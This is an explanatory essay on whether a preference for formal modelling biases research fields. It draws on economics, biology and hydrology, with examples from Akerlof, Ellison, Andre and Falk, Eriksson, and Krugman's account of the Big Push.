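# Does a preference for formal modelling systematically bias the conclusions of research fields?

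## What formal models do, and how they could bias a field

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, written in mathematics or code, from which a researcher derives conclusions by proof, calculation or simulation. Economists, evolutionary biologists, epidemiologists, many political scientists and some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use such models routinely. Other research relies on description, historical documents, interviews or experiments. Most disciplines include both kinds of work but do not always give them equal credit. Economics in particular has a reputation for ranking work with a model above work without one.

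Formal models are attractive partly because they can explain a lot with few assumptions. Jonathan Gruber tells his undergraduates at MIT that economists can, "with very few pretty basic assumptions, explain a wide variety of phenomena". The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright quoted this remark at the start of the slides for her Oxford lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?* (2025).

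People have long complained that this preference has drawbacks, and many of the complaints come from economists. In *Really Reorienting Modern Economics* (2010), the Cambridge economist Tony Lawson collected examples from winners of the Nobel memorial prize. Wassily Leontief wrote in 1982 of "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions", and Milton Friedman wrote in 1999 that economics had become "increasingly an arcane branch of mathematics". Such quotations are better evidence of dissatisfaction than of an actual problem, since eminent people can be wrong about their own field. Whether the dissatisfaction is justified depends on what a model can and cannot show.

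### A model of five restaurants

Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, begins with a couple on holiday who want a calm restaurant with good food. They walk past several quiet places and join the queue for the busiest one, because the other guests seem to know something. Jansson then asks how far one gets by dropping the knowledge and keeping only the copying. In his simulation there are five restaurants. One new guest arrives at each time step, and each guest already seated leaves with a probability of 2%. The new guest picks restaurant *i* with probability

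$$p_i = \frac{(1+n_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}(1+n_j)^{\alpha}}$$

where *n* is the number of guests at a restaurant, the sum below the line runs over all five restaurants, and the added 1 gives an empty restaurant some chance. The exponent α sets how strongly people follow the crowd. Suppose the five places hold 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0 guests. With α = 1, plain proportional copying, the newcomer picks the fullest with probability 10/21, about 48%. With α = 2 the figure is 100/139, about 72%. When Jansson ran the simulation with α = 1, the guests spread unevenly but the lead changed hands over the evening. With α above 1, one restaurant came to dominate.

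The formula and the rules of arrival and departure are the formal model. It assumes that every guest follows the same rule and that nobody knows anything about the food. These assumptions are idealisations, which means that the modeller knows they are false but makes them to keep the model simple enough to use. Tractability is how easily researchers can handle a problem with the modelling techniques they have at the time. Treating people as alike makes a problem more tractable, because the modeller can often write the whole system as a few equations. If each guest has separate tastes and a memory of past meals, the equations usually become too hard to solve. The modeller can still simulate the guests one by one, but Jansson points out that such simulations are harder to understand and need more data to support their extra assumptions.

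The simulation shows that following the crowd is *sufficient* to fill one restaurant and leave the others nearly empty, but not that it is the actual cause, since good cooking could produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart takes another kind of evidence. Jansson cites a music experiment in which only some listeners could see what others had chosen. Among those who couldn't, success was spread more evenly across the songs, and it was easier to predict which songs would do well.

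The simulation also leaves out the cooking, so it provides no evidence about whether the food matters. A reader who concludes that the food makes no difference is treating an assumption of the model as one of its results.

Formal models can also expose errors in verbal reasoning. For example, the fact that people copy one another does not by itself explain why they all end up in the same place. If they copy each option in proportion to how common it is, no lasting favourite emerges. Few people would notice this from the verbal argument alone. In *What good is modeling?*, Dornhaus and Masel (2026), who teach biology students to read theory papers, call it a disproof of principle when a model shows that a verbal hypothesis cannot work as proposed, and a proof of principle when a model shows that a dismissed idea could work after all. They add that such successes are easy to forget, because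 once a model has overturned a belief, teachers pass on the new view in words, as if it had always been self-evident, and the mathematics starts to seem unnecessary. A fair assessment of formal modelling therefore has to include the errors it removed, which are harder to see than any it introduced.

### Three charges that critics run together

A preference for formal models could change which questions researchers study, what a field believes, or how editors, referees and hiring committees judge individual pieces of work. Critics tend to shift between these claims, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

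The British economist John Hicks more or less conceded that formal modelling biases which questions economists study. *Paul Krugman* (2018), an essay on the blog Club Troppo, quotes his defence of assuming perfect competition (a market with so many sellers that none of them can move the price). Hicks accepted that imperfect competition was more realistic, but he thought economic laws had no basis without the unrealistic assumption. He called keeping it "a dangerous step" and granted that it would probably limit the problems economists could treat, but he doubted that most of the excluded problems were capable of much useful theoretical analysis. The essay reads him mildly, as wanting economists to bring the missing factors back in informally or with models built for a specific case. Still, his doubt about the excluded problems shows how easily economists can come to think that the problems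 their models leave out are less worth studying.

Critics speak with most feeling about how work is judged. According to Lawson, appointments, promotions, prizes and prestige in economics almost always depend on formalism. According to another quotation on Cartwright's slides, economists must "derive the way people behave from strict maximisation theory", and colleagues dismiss anyone who argues by example as "anecdotal". George Akerlof describes a similar "hardness bias", in which the reward system favours precise methods over important questions that need imprecise ones. Paul Romer's "mathiness" is instead a fault in the writing itself, mathematics that does not support the words around it. Lawson's statement and the quotation on the slide are testimony, and neither is backed by data on how often this happens.

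A preference for formal modelling can lead a field to undervalue good work or neglect questions without distorting its beliefs. A committee might underrate an excellent study of one factory town, which is unfair to its author, while economists' beliefs about factory towns stay sound because they also read sociologists. A field can also leave a question unstudied and know that it has done so. A strong preference for one method within one discipline could even be good for science as a whole, provided that researchers elsewhere prefer another method and the two groups talk.

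### When an omission becomes an error

Suppose a policy has two effects on household income. The first is easy to model and adds 2 units. The second is hard to model and subtracts 3. The policy therefore makes households poorer by 1 unit, but a field that models only the first effect concludes that it makes them richer by 2 and recommends it.

More papers of the same kind do not remove the error. Suppose that each paper estimates the first effect with random noise that has a standard deviation of 4, and that the papers' average is 2. With four independent papers, the 95% range around that average is roughly −2 to +6, which happens to include the true value. With a hundred papers, it is about 1.2 to 2.8. The extra papers reduce the noise but not the error caused by the omission, so the field is now confident of the wrong sign.

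Each of the hundred papers measured what its authors set out to measure, and none need contain a mistake. The field could have accurately summarised its knowledge as "2 + *x*, and nobody has studied *x*". People go wrong when they quote +2 as *the* effect of the policy, which amounts to setting *x* to zero. They also go wrong when they accept that *x* exists but treat it as too small to matter, since any value below −2 reverses the conclusion. Neglect biases belief only when people read "not modelled" as "false" or "unimportant". The resulting mistake is called bias of omission, an error in a field's overall picture that arises because some causes or questions went unstudied.

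A preference for formal models biases a field systematically only if hard-to-model effects tend to point in the same direction. If the hard-to-model effect had been +3, the same field would have underestimated a good policy, reporting 2 when the true effect was 5. If such effects were positive as often as negative, the preference would cause repeated errors without pushing the field's conclusions in either direction. Hard-to-model effects may well tend to point one way in some subjects, but that needs its own evidence.

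The arithmetic also shows why imprecise work can be worth having. Imagine a historian who can say only that the second effect lies somewhere between −5 and −1. Adding the first effect gives a total between −3 and +1. This is vague, and it does not even settle the sign, but it contains the truth, and it warns a minister against relying on +2. (The historian could be wrong as well. Somebody who likes the policy might put the second effect between 0 and +2, and without explicit assumptions it would be hard for anyone else to find the slip.)

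### When to trust a model with false assumptions

Since every model omits something, a good deal of the argument among economists and philosophers concerns which omissions are harmless.

Friedman gave the best-known answer in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He told economists to judge a model by how well it predicts the things it is supposed to explain, not by whether its assumptions are true. On this view, the restaurant model should be judged by how well it predicts crowds, and the fact that real diners care about food is no criticism of it. This rule can expose some incomplete models. If a government enacted the policy above and statisticians measured the total result, they would find −1 where the model predicted +2, and researchers would know that the model had left something out.

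Many models, however, never produce a prediction to test. Dornhaus and Masel report that population biologists use models more often to show whether an idea is plausible than to derive testable predictions, and they call the demand that every model be testable absurd. Friedman's rule of judging models by their predictions can't be applied to such work. Even when a model does produce a prediction, Lawson notes, testing it means testing all the economic and statistical assumptions together. A researcher whose prediction fails can therefore replace some minor assumption and keep the one that caused the failure.

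In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2007) defended unrealistic assumptions for a different reason. She compared criticising an economic model for them to criticising Galileo for rolling balls down a plane polished as smooth as he could get it. Galileo minimised friction to isolate the effect of gravity, and an assumption that removes a disturbing cause does the same in a model. But she warned that other false assumptions are totally misleading, and that economists may find them hard to avoid. Economics has few basic principles to reason from, so to reach any interesting conclusion modellers have to add details about the invented setting, such as how many goods there are or who knows what. The conclusion then depends on those details, and a rigorous proof of it inside the model doesn't guarantee that it holds in an economy where the details differ.

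The restaurant example can illustrate both kinds of assumption. Assuming that it is not raining would be harmless, and of Galileo's sort. But the crowd forms only through what newcomers can see, so assuming that every newcomer can see how full all five restaurants are is a different kind of assumption.

Cartwright's worry extends beyond mathematics. In *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* (2021), she wrote, "Rigour is often the enemy of evidential diversity", and her example was the randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns a treatment by chance. A field could presumably replace equations with trials and still neglect whatever does not fit a trial. *Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines* disputes her account of models, arguing that many economists are not trying to isolate a cause. (A "nomological machine" is Cartwright's term for an arrangement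 stable and shielded enough to behave in a regular way.) On this alternative account, a good model adds to our knowledge of possible worlds. That seems right about a lot of theory, but it means that an economist who has only explored a possibility has no grounds for announcing +2 for an actual policy.

Lawson doubts that better assumptions would fix the method. The mathematics that economists use, he argues, suits closed systems, in which events of one type regularly go with events of another. Outside astronomy, scientists find most such regularities in laboratories, where the experimenter can isolate a stable mechanism from everything else. Social mechanisms are seldom stable or easy to isolate. Employers exist only in relation to employees, so researchers can't study them alone, and institutions change as people use them, much as English changes as people speak it. Lawson allows exceptions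 where one mechanism dominates the rest, such as rush-hour traffic in a large city or the demand for heating in a very cold climate. He objects to the near-exclusive insistence on formal methods, but accepts formal exercises that someone can justify.

Vromen (2004), in *Conjectural Revisionary Ontology*, had already objected to earlier versions of this argument on the grounds that mainstream economists also aim to identify underlying mechanisms. If he is right, a model can describe one mechanism among many, even in an open world, without implying that events will regularly match the model. The alternative may not fully escape the problem either, since a historian who explains a bank run also needs something to stay stable long enough to describe it. Lawson himself says that one has to investigate the exceptions, which makes his position less sweeping in practice than it sounds.

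In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, the economist Robert Sugden (2009) compared three views of models: that they isolate causes, that they are a way of exploring concepts, and that they are credible worlds parallel to ours. He holds the third. One of his standard examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which counters of two colours move whenever too few of their neighbours match them. Sharply separated districts form even though every counter would have stayed put in a mixed one. Sugden regards the board as an invented world that could have been real, rather than a real city with the details removed. The reader reasons by induction from that world to actual cities, and does so with more confidence when the invented world is more credible.

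Critics question the inference from the model world to the real one. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, calls this induction "putative" and points out that it has to rest on some significant similarity between the two worlds. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, questions whether a model's credibility is a good guide even to what is possible. According to *How fictional accounts can explain*, modellers typically work out the invented world in full, discuss some real regularities informally alongside it, and say very little about how the two connect. Relying on credibility could also bias a field, since economists who have spent twenty years with one family of models may judge its worlds credible because they are used to them.

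Dani Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015) describes economics as a library of models, each good for some settings, from which a skilled economist picks the right one. Biologists have a similar idea. In a standard model of a fish school, every fish swims at constant speed, while most real species alternate between bursts and glides. In *The Lost Art of Mathematical Modelling*, Gyllingberg, Birhane and Sumpter (2023) accept both descriptions, although they contradict each other, because they are useful for different questions. But they also raise the main objection to relying on a library of models. In an open-ended system, they argue, there is no uncontested way to tell whether the things a modeller left out are irrelevant, so the library can't settle which model to use. It also contains only what somebody has managed to model, so even a large library could have a hundred models of the +2 and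 none of the −3. Gyllingberg and colleagues believe that mathematical biologists spend too much time analysing existing models and too little formulating new ones, and they urge colleagues to build models without fear that these will prove intractable.

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed that researchers study the same problem with several models, each simplified in a different way, and trust the results that the models share. A shared result is less likely to be an artefact of one model's false simplifying assumption. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, claim that economists already do something similar when they refine a model, because they check systematically which results depend on which assumptions. They also claim that this practice has value as evidence.

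Agreement between models has that value only where the models differ. Suppose somebody varied the number of restaurants, the rate at which guests leave and how strongly they follow the crowd, and a favourite emerged every time. Every version would still leave out the cooking. Similarly, five models of the policy's first effect might all give about +2, but their agreement would be no evidence about the second effect. Levins's method protects against the idealisations that somebody thinks to vary, and modellers are least likely to vary the assumptions they all make because nobody can do the mathematics without them.

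### Three questions for a case

All of these disputes depend largely on three questions: whether anyone can observe the outcome, which assumptions the result depends on, and what the available models have in common. The answers vary from case to case, so the charge of bias is easier to assess for one actual episode than in general.

1. What did the preferred model leave out? Every model leaves out nearly everything, so an answer has to name a particular cause or question.
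2. Was the field's conclusion wrong because of it? This takes evidence from outside the model about what is true, and some reason to blame the omission rather than poor data or politics.
3. What corrected it? If a better model did, formal work repaired an error it had helped to make, and the cost was the delay. If new data did, it matters whether the field accepted them or explained them away. Sometimes nothing has corrected the conclusion yet, and then it may be too early to call it wrong.

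## How researchers judge one another's work: surveys, experiments and citation counts

George Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics, gave the fullest account of hardness bias in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020). He explained how a field could come to reward precise methods too much, and described the resulting neglect of important problems as "sins of omission".

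"Hard" here means more than mathematical. According to Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as 'soft'*, a news report on the paper, Akerlof describes a common ranking of subjects from physics at the hard end to history at the soft end. Within economics, quantitative methods count as harder than qualitative ones, and causal identification counts as particularly hard. Causal identification is a research design that separates the effect of one cause from everything that varies with it. If a school admits applicants by lottery, for instance, an economist can compare the winners with the losers without worrying that keener families chose the school. Such a study may contain no theory, so economists could do less theory and more measurement, as they have in recent decades, and still have the bias Akerlof describes.

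### Why hardness might win

Akerlof sees a trade-off between hardness and importance. An economist might have three years to study either the effect of that school lottery on test scores or why people in one declining region stopped trusting banks. The first project will give a precise answer to a fairly small question, and the second a vague answer to what may be a large one. A sensible profession would want some of each. Akerlof thinks economics rewards precision too heavily, so that a little extra hardness makes up for a large loss of importance, though he doesn't object to precision itself.

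*Akerlof 2020* (2020), a blogger's summary, briefly sets out Akerlof's three reasons for the bias towards hardness in economics. First, economists are proud of being closer to physics than the other social sciences are. Second, a referee can judge whether a proof or an estimate is sound more easily than whether a question matters. Third, if economics rewards hardness, it attracts people who like it, and they go on to reward it in others. Akerlof describes a feedback loop in which biased rewards make economists value hardness more for its own sake, which makes the rewards more biased.

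If referees can check "hard" research more reliably, they have a good reason to give it some extra credit, because a journal that selected papers for importance alone would depend heavily on its editors' tastes and friendships. Akerlof therefore needs the stronger claim that referees give hard research more extra credit than the more reliable checking justifies, which is much more difficult to show.

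Akerlof also names three consequences. First, new ideas are at a disadvantage because they usually lack the tools for precise work that come with an established theory. Second, researchers become too specialised. Third, tenure committees, which decide who gets a permanent post, give great weight to publication in five journals (the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and *Econometrica*). He calls this the curse of the top five.

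George Akerlof's examples of omission include the failure to predict the 2008 financial crisis, but most concern motivation, particularly the stories people tell themselves when they make a decision. He applies this to the Soviet Union, smoking, global warming and Robert Shiller's explanation of how the Great Depression unfolded. In *George Akerlof* (2020), a podcast interview from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, with which he works closely, he criticised economists' tendency to describe people as if they were economists themselves, choosing the best bundle of apples and oranges they can afford, and to carry this over to almost every other decision. On global warming, he counted the question of why people tell themselves the stories they do about it as just as much a part of the economics as the physical problem. He also said that existing economics has a great deal to teach, including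 about how governments should support people and markets in a crisis.

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) add another omission, research on the very long-term future. They argue that hardness bias is the main barrier keeping academic economists away from this work, most of which would have to be interdisciplinary, qualitative or otherwise soft. This is plausible, since nobody can run a trial whose outcome arrives in 300 years. But Noy and Noy, like Akerlof, chose their example because it fits. A list of neglected topics doesn't show that hardness bias caused the neglect. Economists might also avoid the far future because they have no useful way of studying it, or because nobody pays them to.

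### Ellison's model of drifting standards

Akerlof's argument takes off from a formal model by Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, who wanted to explain why economics papers had become so long and so slow to publish. Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, gives each paper two kinds of quality. The importance of its main idea is *q*. Everything that referees usually ask authors to improve is *r*: generality, robustness checks, extensions, exposition and discussion of related work. The profession considers a paper worth publishing if

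$$\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r \ge z$$

where α is the weight on ideas and *z* is the standard. Each academic has one unit of time and writes one paper for the only journal. He first decides how much of the time to spend on the idea, which fixes *q*, though with some luck involved. Referees then assess *q* and work out how much *r* the paper would need in order to pass. The author revises, and can now improve only *r*. Finally the editor accepts the best papers until the journal is full.

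Suppose that one paper has *q* = 8 and *r* = 3, another has *q* = 4 and *r* = 9, and the standard is 6. With α = 0.7, the paper with the better idea scores 6.5 and gets in, while the other scores 5.5 and doesn't. With α = 0.3, the scores are 4.5 and 7.5, and the decisions reverse. Ellison found that a range of values of α can sustain themselves, because authors divide their time between ideas and revisions according to how much everybody expects ideas and polish to count. The model has no mechanism that moves the profession towards the better of these conventions.

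He then lets the convention change. Referees learn it from the revisions that others demand of them and from whether editors accept the papers they have refereed. If referees ask for more than authors can deliver, the editor still has to fill the journal, so he accepts some papers that the referees thought had fallen short. Many of these papers have modest ideas but have been revised very heavily. The referees correctly conclude that the overall standard is lower than they thought, but wrongly conclude that *r* counts for more than they thought.

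On its own, this mechanism soon stops having an effect because the referees' beliefs stabilise. Ellison therefore adds a small bias by assuming that academics think their own work is slightly better than it is. When others ask them for heavy revisions, they infer that the standard is higher than it is and apply that standard to the next author. They therefore keep asking for slightly too much, and the weight on *r* rises slowly for decades, though it stops rising well before ideas cease to matter.

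In the terms that Dornhaus and Masel use for biology, this is a proof of principle. It shows that a profession can drift towards rewarding the wrong thing even though no one in it prefers the result, but not that economics did so. *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison's companion paper on the data, found that most of the slowdown remained unexplained after considering causes such as more complex papers and a larger profession, and suggested changing norms as a possible reason.

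Ellison's *r* also differs from Akerlof's hardness, because a long discussion of earlier literature raises *r* without making a paper any harder in Akerlof's sense. Ellison's figures suggest that the growth of *r* had little to do with mathematics in particular. Between 1975 and 1999 the average article grew from about 15 pages to 31 in *Econometrica*, a highly mathematical journal, but also from about 23 to 39 in the *American Journal of Sociology* and from 59 to 92 in the *Harvard Law Review*. Ellison's model explains how a convention can drift, but Akerlof's argument is needed to explain why it would drift towards equations and clean experiments rather than, for example, longer footnotes.

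### What economists say they value

Akerlof argues that how researchers judge work affects which questions they study. Researchers have since gathered some evidence on both the judgments and the choice of questions, but none of the studies discussed here measured whether a field's conclusions are wrong.

The largest of these studies is a pair of surveys by two economists in Germany, reported in *What's Worth Knowing?* (Andre and Falk, 2025). Andre and Falk used about 177,000 articles in 400 economics journals to identify 53,779 active researchers who had written them, and in 2020 invited them all to take part, along with 9,441 doctoral students. Almost 10,000 people (15.6%) did, and the main analysis covers 7,794 published economists. Respondents saw ten trade-offs between research aims, such as pure against applied theory, and said for each whether economics should move in one direction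 or the other, or was about right. The questions on topics had respondents divide 100 points among 19 branches of economics to show how much of the literature each should take up.

Opinions varied widely, but more than half of the respondents favoured the same direction on most of the trade-offs. Sixty-one percent wanted more applied theory and less pure theory, while only 16% wanted the reverse. Fifty-six percent wanted economists to work on more important questions even if that meant weaker causal identification, while 26% wanted the opposite. The average respondent would also have spread research more evenly across topics. For example, respondents thought finance's share of the literature was almost 10 percentage points too high, and the shares of economic history and public economics were too low.

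To understand why the change so many economists want hasn't happened, Andre and Falk considered whether it was already under way and publication was just slow. They found no sign of this, and the gap between the actual and the preferred mix of topics had grown by about 7 percentage points over the previous decade. They also checked whether the people in charge were content with the existing mix, but members of editorial and advisory boards at the top 50 journals gave much the same answers as everyone else.

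Early in 2022 they surveyed another 1,136 economists and asked them to guess how respondents had answered in 2020.

| Proposed change | Economists in favour | Board members in favour | Economists' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important questions, even with weaker causal identification | 56% | 54% | 32% |
| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 69% | 41% |
| More disruptive and less incremental work | 67% | 65% | 37% |

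On each question, more than 90% of economists guessed too low. Andre and Falk infer that the profession may be stuck. In the second survey, 80% of economists agreed that publishing in a high-level journal was central to their choice of topic. If they believe that colleagues want conventional work, they will produce it. Those colleagues then see conventional work everywhere and conclude that others want it too. The blogger who summarised Akerlof's paper complained that it had too little on such network effects, and the survey partly fills that gap.

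The guesses may be weaker evidence than they look. Respondents had to estimate how many economists wanted more of something, how many wanted less, and how many thought the present state about right. Someone with no idea might put roughly a third in each group, and the average guesses of 32%, 41% and 37% aren't far from that, so some of the apparent misperception could be ignorance. Respondents' answers about their own experience are better evidence, and 62% said they could more easily publish a paper that puts causal identification first than one that puts the importance of the question first. This is still a perception, and Andre and Falk note that no objective measure of the actual incentives exists.

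The surveys have other limits. Andre and Falk weighted the answers so that the sample matched the profession in age, sex, region, field and success, but weighting can't correct for the possibility that discontented economists were more likely to respond. It is also easy to favour "important" questions, and two economists who both want more of them may each be thinking of their own. However, Andre and Falk presented some of the trade-offs to another 259 economists and asked whether the changes they favoured were feasible, and whether they were desirable despite the drawbacks. Between 88% and 97% said yes, depending on the question.

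The results for Akerlof's argument are mixed. They support his claim that the work economics rewards differs from the work economists value, at least as economists see it. They fit less well with his suggestion that the field has come to consist of people who like hardness for its own sake, because most economists say they would give up some hardness. Doctoral students, who mostly hadn't yet faced selection by journals and tenure committees, gave similar answers to older economists. There were still some signs of selection. Theorists, methods researchers and economists who had published in a top-five journal put less weight on policy relevance than others did, and economists who agreed more with the current state of research were slightly happier in their jobs.

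None of the ten trade-offs directly compares formal models with work that does not use them. The closest is the one about pure theory, but applied theory can be just as mathematical. The surveys are therefore relevant to how economists judge work and which questions they take up, but they show dissatisfaction with hardness in general, not with modelling in particular.

### A meaningless equation

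Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and felt that his new colleagues often used mathematics to make a paper look impressive. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested whether this works. He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from real, well-regarded papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about job-seekers with a criminal record, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

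Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times, presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for. On average, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without.

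The effect depended on what people had studied. The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% range, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
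| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |

Readers trained in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the abstract higher when it included the equation. Eriksson's account of the medical graduates is unclear. His summary lists them among the groups in which he did not find the effect, but his discussion says that the bias appeared only outside mathematics, science and technology, which could include medicine. They rated the abstract with the equation 3 points higher, but there were only 16 of them, so the result is consistent with no effect and also with one as large as that among humanities and social science graduates.

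The effect was no weaker among people who had read more than 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that readers who can't evaluate an equation are in awe of it, but he notes that he did not test this explanation and that the groups may differ in other ways. He cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

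This is the only study here that changed the mathematics and nothing else, so it gives the cleanest evidence that mathematics itself can alter a judgment of quality. But its conditions differed from those of journal review. The readers earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, and probably few were specialists in either topic. Unlike them, a referee reads the whole paper and can ask what the symbols mean.

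The result also seems to fit economics badly. Economists have a lot of mathematical training, and if such training makes readers less easily impressed by mathematics, a meaningless equation shouldn't impress them. The readers most at risk would be those in fields where a few people use mathematics and most of their colleagues can't check it. If economists do respect models too much, it is probably for other reasons, such as those Akerlof suggests.

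### Equations and citations in biology

Biologists appear to react in the opposite way. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) examined all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals in ecology and evolution. For each paper, they calculated the number of equations per page, counting only those set on separate lines, and looked up how often other researchers had cited it by May 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations.

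Equation-heavy papers lost citations from non-theoretical papers, which cited them 35% less for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers cited them about as often as any others, and cited long, equation-dense papers somewhat more. Fawcett and Higginson classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a suitable sense, and this rule was right about 85% of the time when they checked 200 citing papers by hand. The result also held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so it did not depend on an aversion to any mathematics at all.

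Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some equations to an appendix, where they did not seem to reduce citations. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the estimated effect of appendix equations is close to zero but has a 95% range from 35% fewer citations to 52% more. That range includes the 28% loss they found for equations in the main text. In *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, a University of Bristol press release on the study, they preferred to keep the mathematics and add more text explaining its assumptions, if journals would allow the space.

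Several readers replied in the same journal, accepting the numbers but not the interpretation. Chitnis and Smith (2012) thought the title of their reply, *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, described the finding better, and they doubted that citation counts alone measure the value of scientific work. Fernandes (2012) made a similar point using the physicist Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics. He wrote that readers can understand the theory from the book without mathematics but will never be able to do meaningful work in the field. Gibbons (2012) raised what seems the most serious difficulty, which is that papers with many equations also tend to have more theoretical content, and biologists may cite them less because they have less use for theory. Citation counts alone can't show whether the equations or the theory are responsible, so there is very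 little evidence that an author could gain citations by removing equations.

The study might not be a counterexample to the complaint about formal models, although it looks like one, because all 649 papers had already got past referees and editors. If the referees gave extra credit for mathematics, a paper with many equations could get published with a weaker idea than a paper without them, just as a high *r* makes up for a low *q* in Ellison's formula. The published mathematical papers would then have weaker ideas on average, and other biologists would cite them less even if no reader minded equations. Alternatively, the referees may have been neutral and the equations put readers off. The citation data fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require looking at the papers that the journals rejected.

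The study does establish that acceptance by a journal and use by colleagues are different rewards, and that work can receive much of one and little of the other. Both concern how researchers judge work. If empirical biologists do avoid mathematical papers, this may also affect what they believe, but in the opposite direction from the one critics of economics fear, because biologists would go on using verbal arguments that a model had already refuted.

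### Habit in the choice of a model

A preference for formal modelling would do less damage if researchers chose the right model for each problem. Dani Rodrik's defence of economics as a library of models depends on their doing so. Evidence on how researchers choose comes from hydrology, where several competing computer models calculate how rain becomes river flow. In *Legacy, Rather Than Adequacy, Drives the Selection of Hydrological Models*, Addor and Melsen (2019) examined about 1,500 papers and found that in 74% of them they could predict the model used from the first author's institution alone.

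Some of this is harmless. For example, a department in the Alps may use a model that handles snow well because it studies snow-fed rivers. Experienced users of a model are also less likely to misapply it. The 74% figure is most informative when compared with the success rate of always guessing the most popular model. Still, if researchers chose models mainly to suit the question, their employer would probably predict the choice less accurately. The finding is more about how researchers study a question than which questions they study. Because it concerns a choice among formal models, it is not evidence that hydrologists undervalue other kinds of work.

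Such habits could affect beliefs through the uncertainty that a group reports. Puy and Saltelli (2023), in *Mind the hubris*, count attachment to a model among the dangers of making models ever more detailed. They point out that large scientific models often consist of thousands of lines of code added over decades, which must make them hard to abandon. Adding detail also adds parameters whose values researchers don't know exactly. Testing one parameter at ten values takes ten runs of the model, but testing every combination of ten such parameters takes ten billion, which is impractical if the model is slow to run. Puy and Saltelli warn that researchers who skip these tests will report estimates that look more accurate than they are. A second group with a different model might get a different answer and expose the problem, but only if somebody compares the two.

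## Development economics: an idea dropped because it could not be modelled

The main idea in 1950s research on how poor countries grow depended on economies of scale, which means that a factory's cost per unit falls as it produces more. Nobody knew how to build this into a formal model of a whole economy. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Paul Krugman argues that economists dropped the idea for this reason and took it up again a generation later, once they could model it.

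Krugman thinks economists are basically right to insist on models, and he made his name by bringing economies of scale into models of trade. This makes him credible when he says that formalism did damage, but it also gives him a personal reason to see the arrival of models with economies of scale as the turning point.

### A shoe factory with 20,000 workers

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan published a paper on how to industrialise eastern and south-eastern Europe. He imagined taking 20,000 unemployed workers off the land and employing them in one large shoe factory, at wages much higher than their previous incomes. On its own the factory would probably lose money, because its workers would spend most of their wages on things other than shoes and their neighbours would still be too poor to buy many. If factories for many other goods opened at the same time, each factory's workers would be customers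 for the rest, and all the factories might be profitable. Economists call this kind of coordinated investment a "Big Push".

Krugman points out that the argument needs two assumptions. The first is economies of scale, since without them an investor could open a small shoe factory to suit a small market. The second is that modern employers pay more than traditional ones, so that moving people into factories enlarges the market. A country can then stay poor even though it has the workers and technology to be richer, because no single investor gains by going first.

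Other economists developed related ideas over the next 15 years. Gunnar Myrdal wrote in 1957 of "circular and cumulative causation", in which both growth and stagnation reinforce themselves. Albert Hirschman, in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), rejected a push across all industries at once. He wanted governments to promote a few key industries with strong "linkages" and then deal with the resulting imbalances. A car plant has a backward linkage if it buys enough steel to make a domestic steel mill worth building. The mill has a forward linkage if its cheaper steel makes toolmaking profitable. Hirschman presented his book as an argument against people like Rosenstein-Rodan, but Krugman thinks the two had far more in common with each other than with where mainstream economics was heading.

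### Why economists stopped discussing it

Until about 1975, economists knew how to model a whole economy only by assuming perfect competition, which is hard to reconcile with economies of scale. If the largest shoe factory has the lowest costs, it can undercut the others until only a few are left, and the survivors can influence the price of shoes. Economists had a standard theory of monopoly but no general theory of a few large rivals, let alone of an economy full of them. Hicks had defended the assumption of perfect competition because he believed theory could do little without it.

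Krugman imagines Rosenstein-Rodan submitting his paper after 1960. A referee would have asked why nobody built a smaller factory. Told that the paper assumed economies of scale, the referee would have replied that this implied imperfect competition, which nobody could model, so the paper made no sense. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, the ideas of Hirschman and Myrdal seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless", although on his account no new evidence had refuted them.

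Krugman finds some confirmation in the success of Arthur Lewis, who in 1954 described a poor economy with so much surplus labour on the land that industry could expand without running short of workers. Krugman thinks the evidence for surplus labour is weak and the idea is less interesting than the Big Push. But Lewis had left out economies of scale, so theorists could model his idea with the tools they had, and they wrote a great many papers about it.

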